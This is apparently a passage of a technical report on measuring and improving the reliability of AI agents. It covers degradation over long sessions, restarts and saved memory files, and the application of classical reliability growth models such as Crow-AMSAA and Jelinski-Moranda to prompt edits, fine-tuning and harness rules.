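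An agent with several duties needs a separate availability figure for each. In Wu's system, a backup job failed silently for 60 days, longer than the study. Counting the whole system as down for that time would be as misleading as ignoring the failure.

### Whether a restart makes an agent as good as new

A restart with an empty context and clean files returns an agent to its starting state, unless the outside world has changed. Operators often want to keep the agent's files because they hold useful notes and scripts, but those files can also preserve the cause of a failure. In one of Wu's failures, the agent wrote "task complete" notes into HEARTBEAT.md, which its harness treated as a control file. For the next 13 hours, the harness deleted every reply before it reached the user. Clearing the context alone would not have helped, because the cause was a file on disk.

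*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of carrying history from task to task. Agents did the same tasks in fresh sessions and in long sessions, where the conversation and the agent's own files carried over. One benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, contributed 420 software issues, with up to 40 in a session. The researchers reset the code repository to the right version before each issue, so an earlier bad patch couldn't spoil a later task. The other benchmark, GAIA2, simulates a smartphone assistant, and the agent's mistakes in its calendar or contacts stayed in place for later tasks.

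The table gives the SWE-Bench Pro results. In the standard set-up, the harness summarised older history whenever the conversation approached 200,000 tokens. The last column comes from sessions with a million-token context window, which kept nearly all of the history.

| Model | Single-run success, fresh → long session | pass^3, fresh → long session | Change in single-run success with nearly all history kept |
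|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% → 50.2% | 44.0% → 40.0% | −7.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% → 53.6% | 44.5% → 36.9% | −4.3 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% → 44.3% | 41.2% → 30.5% | −15.1 points |

Long sessions hardly changed the average success rate of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but they made success less consistent. Across both benchmarks, the share of tasks solved in every run fell in eight of nine comparisons, while the share solved at least once barely changed. An agent in a long session can still solve the same tasks, but its success depends more on what happened earlier in that session.

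GPT-5.4's figures can't all be right, though. In long sessions it solved 60.2% of the issues at least once. If it solved only 36.9% in all three runs (its pass^3), its single-run success rate could be at most 52.4%, which is lower than the reported rate. If the other two figures are correct, its pass^3 was at least 40.4% and fell by at most about 4 points, instead of 7.6.

### Whether growing context acts like wear

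On GAIA2, Froger and colleagues found no clear link between a task's position in the session and the change in its success rate. If accumulating context wore agents out, results would get worse as the session went on. Agents did write less and take fewer steps, but they did so from the second task on, long before the context was full, which looks more like a change in working habits than wear.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, did show something like wear. It solved fewer issues as sessions went on and almost stopped running tests. It scored 20.2 points lower in long sessions than in fresh ones. Training it inside long sessions, on smartphone-assistant tasks that involved no software work, reduced the gap to 6.0 points. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of decline through training.

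The best evidence that a very long context does harm comes from the million-token sessions, where all three models did worse with nearly all the history kept than with summaries. But a summary isn't a full repair, because in the two tasks after each one, agents put in more effort again but their success rate did not measurably recover.

Some of the harm comes from what an agent leaves behind, such as scripts. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it on later tasks. Among 1,574 runs with scripts of this sort, runs whose scripts had a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The comparison doesn't adjust for the model or the task, but a faulty script can still become a common cause of failure for every later task that uses it. Calculating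 MTBF as if failures were independent would then hide long runs of failures in a few bad sessions.

Saved files can also make an agent better than new. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let coding assistants explore a simulated island for 30 hours. The harness cleared the context every hour but kept the memory files. Afterwards, these agents generally did better than agents new to the island at jobs such as building a tall tower. But one agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock couldn't be placed, and only later found that it could. When the researchers deleted a false belief from an agent's memory, the agent's performance improved. Operators should therefore consider checking saved files for errors instead of wiping them or keeping them unchecked.

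Reports from longer deployments describe failures that short tests would miss, but each is a single case, so they give no failure rate. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), an agent that had to deliver a daily digest worked normally for a week, was idle for three weeks, then tried to deliver all the missing issues on the last day. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) follows one software project over months. In three consecutive sessions, the agent proposed building a component that already existed, although the documents describing it were in its context each time.

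*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) goes further and concludes that the hazard accelerates over long runs. Its own projections of 42% success after 8 steps and 24% after 100 fit this badly, because success would fall that slowly only if the hazard dropped.

Conventional programs can also degrade while they run, for example by failing to release memory. Engineers call this software aging and call planned restarts rejuvenation. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026) applies the idea to the servers that run language models. Clearing an agent's context does not fix an aging server, so an operator may need to schedule agent and server restarts separately.

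Planned restarts help only if the failure rate rises as a session goes on. To test this, the company could put its tasks in random order, then randomly choose which sessions to restart after every task and which to leave running. If both groups fail equally often, restarting doesn't reduce failures, and it discards whatever the agent has learned during the session. The comparison should treat each session as one unit, because failures within a session may share a cause.

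### Failures that follow a power of test time

Repairs that change the agent raise a different question, which is whether failures become rarer over months of testing and fixing. In the 1960s, J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed that machines under development often improved in a regular way. When Duane plotted cumulative failures per hour against total test time, with both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line. In the 1970s, Larry Crow turned this into a statistical model at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA). In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by test time t is

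N(t) = λtᵝ.

If β is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate and the repairs achieve nothing. If β is below 1, failures become rarer, and if it is above 1 they become more frequent. The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve, βN(t)/t, so the current MTBF is

t / (βN(t)).

To estimate β, testers record the time tᵢ of each of n failures in a test of length T and calculate n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ). Early failures make the estimate smaller.

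Suppose testers run an agent for 100 hours, try to fix the cause of each failure, and record 20 failures, which give a β of 0.7. The average time between failures so far is 5 hours, but the current MTBF is 100 / (0.7 × 20), or 7.1 hours, because the later intervals were longer.

| Total test time | Expected failures so far | Current MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 20 | 7.1 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 100 | 14.3 hours |
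| 10,000 hours | 502 | 28.4 hours |

Ten times as much testing doubles the MTBF. Raising it to 71 hours, ten times the present value, would take about 215,000 hours of testing. Running 100 copies of the agent at once would shorten that to 90 days, but people would still have to diagnose and repair about 4,300 failures.

The estimate of β is also very uncertain. With 20 failures, its 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 1.04, so the data don't rule out that the repairs had no effect. Over that range, the expected number of failures by 1,000 hours varies from 54 to 219.

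### A finite stock of faults

The Jelinski-Moranda model, from 1972, starts from the faults themselves. A program contains K faults, each causes failures at the same rate φ, and testers remove one fault after each failure. Before the ith failure, the failure rate is

φ(K − i + 1).

If a program has 50 faults and each causes one failure per 500 hours, its MTBF starts at 10 hours. The MTBF rises to 20 hours after 25 repairs, 50 hours after 40, and 500 hours after 49. The last few repairs bring most of the gain, whereas in the Crow-AMSAA model progress keeps slowing down.

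*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) lists the other assumptions: failures are independent and equally severe, testing resembles real use, and every repair is immediate and adds no new fault.

Goel and Okumoto used a smooth curve for a similar idea:

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)).

Here m(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, a is the total number that testing will ever reveal, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. A later model by Musa and Okumoto has no fixed total and uses m(t) = ln(1 + λ₀θt)/θ, where λ₀ is the failure rate at the start and θ sets how quickly that rate falls. In this model, failures never stop, because later repairs tend to fix rarer problems.

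These curves can match on past failures and still give very different forecasts. In the table, every curve passes through 20 failures at 100 hours and has a current MTBF of 7.1 hours.

| Model | Failures by 500 hours | Failures by 1,000 hours | MTBF at 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow-AMSAA | 62 | 100 | 14 hours |
| Musa-Okumoto | 50 | 66 | 41 hours |
| Goel-Okumoto | 39 | 41 | 3,100 hours |

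The Goel-Okumoto figure is so high because the curve levels off at about 41 failures in total, and testers have found nearly all of them by 1,000 hours. Whether an agent has a fixed number of faults therefore matters far more than how well the curve fits the first 100 hours.

### Whether agents meet the assumptions

Yim doubts that it makes sense to assume a fixed stock of faults, even for conventional software that changes every week, because developers add new faults while removing old ones. Yim's data cover seven years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users, and one-parameter curves fit the data poorly.

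Goel and Okumoto adapted the Jelinski-Moranda model to imperfect repairs, so that the failure rate falls to φ(K − p(i − 1)). Yim calls p the probability of an imperfect repair, but the formula works only if p is the probability that a repair succeeds. At p = 1 it reduces to the Jelinski-Moranda model, and at p = 0 repairs don't lower the failure rate.

It is hard to tell whether a repair to an agent has worked. Suppose an agent fails a task at random on 10% of runs. A tester sees one failure, rewords the prompt and reruns the task. The rerun has a 90% chance of passing even if the new wording made no difference. The tester needs 29 passes in a row to rule out an unchanged 10% failure rate at 95% confidence, and most people stop well before that.

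Some chance failures may remain no matter how many repairs are made. Mishra and colleagues mention allowing for this by adding a constant failure rate to one that declines with repairs. If chance errors alone cause 2 failures per 100 hours, the MTBF can never exceed 50 hours, and a curve that omits the constant rate will eventually overestimate it.

Growth can also stall because new kinds of failure replace the ones that have been repaired, as happened in Wu's system. Silent failures kept appearing there at a roughly constant rate as the defences accumulated, which corresponds to a β of about 1. When Wu turned the lesson from a failure into an automatic scan of the whole code base, that kind of failure did not return during the study. Failures that led only to a single fix did recur, one of them at eight other places within two days. An audit of 15 incidents found that the earlier checks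 would have fully caught none of them, while the checks added afterwards would block 13 if they happened again. This evidence comes from one system that was still under development, and it was judged by the person who ran the system and an AI assistant.

A growth curve is also only reliable if failures are detected equally well throughout. If a company adds better checks halfway through, it will find more failures and β will rise, even if the agent is improving. If reviewers get tired and miss more failures, β will fall even if the agent is no better.

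### What different repairs do

A prompt edit usually makes a failure less common but doesn't eliminate it. After Wu edited one job's prompt to tell the model not to invent claims, the targeted patterns became 53% to 92% less common. Because the model reads the whole prompt on every task, an edit can also affect tasks that never failed.

Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, changes much more. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after fine-tuning on Thinkingbox's booking scenario, with 20 runs per task. The average success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%. The rate rose on 62 of the 104 tasks, fell on 24 and stayed the same on 18.

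Many of these changes are noise. A task whose true success rate stayed at 50% would still show a different number of successes after training about seven times in eight. By Milletarì and Kundu's test, only 35 of the 86 changes in the booking scenario were clear at 95% confidence, and they don't say how many of the 35 were for the worse. Across all five scenarios, 291 tasks improved and 126 worsened, but only 164 of these 417 changes were clear.

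Pass@20 hardly moved, and even pass@5 showed no clear gain, so training seems to have made many failures rarer without removing them. In the Jelinski-Moranda model, by contrast, a repair removes one fault completely and changes nothing else.

Replacing the model can undo earlier progress. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports a success rate for GPT-5.4 of 68% on travel bookings and 63% on car insurance. The newer GPT-6 Astra scores lower on both, at 56% and 47%, but slightly higher on support work at a consulting firm, at 57% against 55%. A company that had spent months fixing GPT-5.4's booking failures couldn't assume that the new model would fail in the same places or that the existing fixes would suit it.

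### Turning failures into rules

Rules in the harness come closest to classical repair, because the model stays the same and each rule acts only in a particular situation. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) studied such rules on 87 command-line tasks. In one failure, an agent started a server, confirmed that it responded and finished its work. The server shut down when the agent's session ended, so the grader found nothing running. The rule added for this failure applies only to tasks that need a service to keep running. If the agent tries to stop too early, the harness prompts it to restart the server in a separate session and test it again.

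Agarwal and Jain derived the rules by examining failed runs and grouping them by cause. Before settling on 11 rules for one model, they evaluated 13 configurations and dropped several broad rules because runs tended to break when those rules fired.

Each task was run twice, and the number of tasks passed both times rose for all three versions of GPT-5.6: from 44 to 47 for Luna, from 48 to 53 for Terra and from 56 to 64 for Sol. Each of these gains is an imprecise estimate. The share of tasks Sol solved at least once changed by only 1.2 points, so the rules mostly made existing abilities more dependable.

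A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the rules themselves helped. On the 14 tasks that Terra's rules covered, the agent made 28 attempts under each condition.

| Condition | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| No rules | 11 |
| The real rules | 17 |
| Interruptions at the same moments, with general advice | 10 |
| A general instruction to verify the work | 11 |
| A general instruction to reconsider | 12 |

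Interrupting the agent or asking it to check its work did not help, so the rules probably helped because of their content. In the main comparison, the real rules and the general advice differed by 25 points (95% interval 7 to 46), with a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. On 16 other tasks the rules never fired and success hardly changed, with 21 successes in 32 attempts against 20 without them. This fits the classical assumption that a repair does not affect performance elsewhere.

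Failures on the covered tasks dropped only by about a third, from 17 to 11. The eight families of rules covered 14 tasks, fewer than two tasks per family. If most causes of failure are this narrow, each new rule will help with only a few tasks, and progress will slow as it does in the Crow-AMSAA model. Agarwal and Jain, who work at the company Failproof AI, developed the rules on the same benchmark, so the rules may help less on new tasks.

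FIRE measures agents once before and once after a set of repairs, which is too few points to show a curve. No published study appears to have fitted a reliability growth model to an agent's failures over successive repairs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the Goel-Okumoto curve for agents, but uses it to describe the chance that a single run has succeeded by a certain step, with no repairs involved. The nearest real applications may be to self-driving cars. Mishra and colleagues cite studies that fitted growth models to California's records of disengagements, which occur when a self-driving system hands control back to a person or a person takes over.

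### When to fit a growth curve and when to restart it

A growth curve is reasonable while the model, the mix of tasks and the definition of failure stay the same and the only changes are small repairs for observed failures. The testers should draw new tasks throughout, because if they keep rerunning the tasks that prompted the repairs, the curve will show how well they have fitted the agent to those tasks. For an agent that works on request, the number of tasks can replace hours in every formula.

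| Change | What to do with the curve |
|---|---|
| A prompt edit or harness rule aimed at one failure | Continue, after rerunning old tasks to see whether anything else broke |
| A rewritten prompt, new tools or wider permissions | Restart |
| Fine-tuning | Restart |
| A new model, including an unannounced update by the provider | Restart |
| New kinds of users or tasks | Restart |
| A stricter grader or better monitoring | Regrade the old runs by the new standard, or restart |

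Restarting the curve means setting both the test time and the failure count to zero. If a company instead adds the new model's failures to the old model's total, any improvement from the new model will look like the result of repairs, and any decline will look like a sudden failure by the company's engineers.

Before relying on a curve, the company should use it to predict the next stretch of testing. For the agent with 20 failures in 100 hours, another 50 hours would do little to show which curve is wrong, since the Crow-AMSAA curve predicts 6.6 more failures and the Goel-Okumoto curve 5.9. Over another 400 hours, they predict 42 and 19, usually a large enough difference to tell. Seventeen copies of the agent could run those 400 hours in a day, but the test can go only as fast as the repairs. If people need half a day to diagnose and fix each failure, 42 failures will take one engineer about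 a month, and the agent's underlying model has to stay the same throughout.
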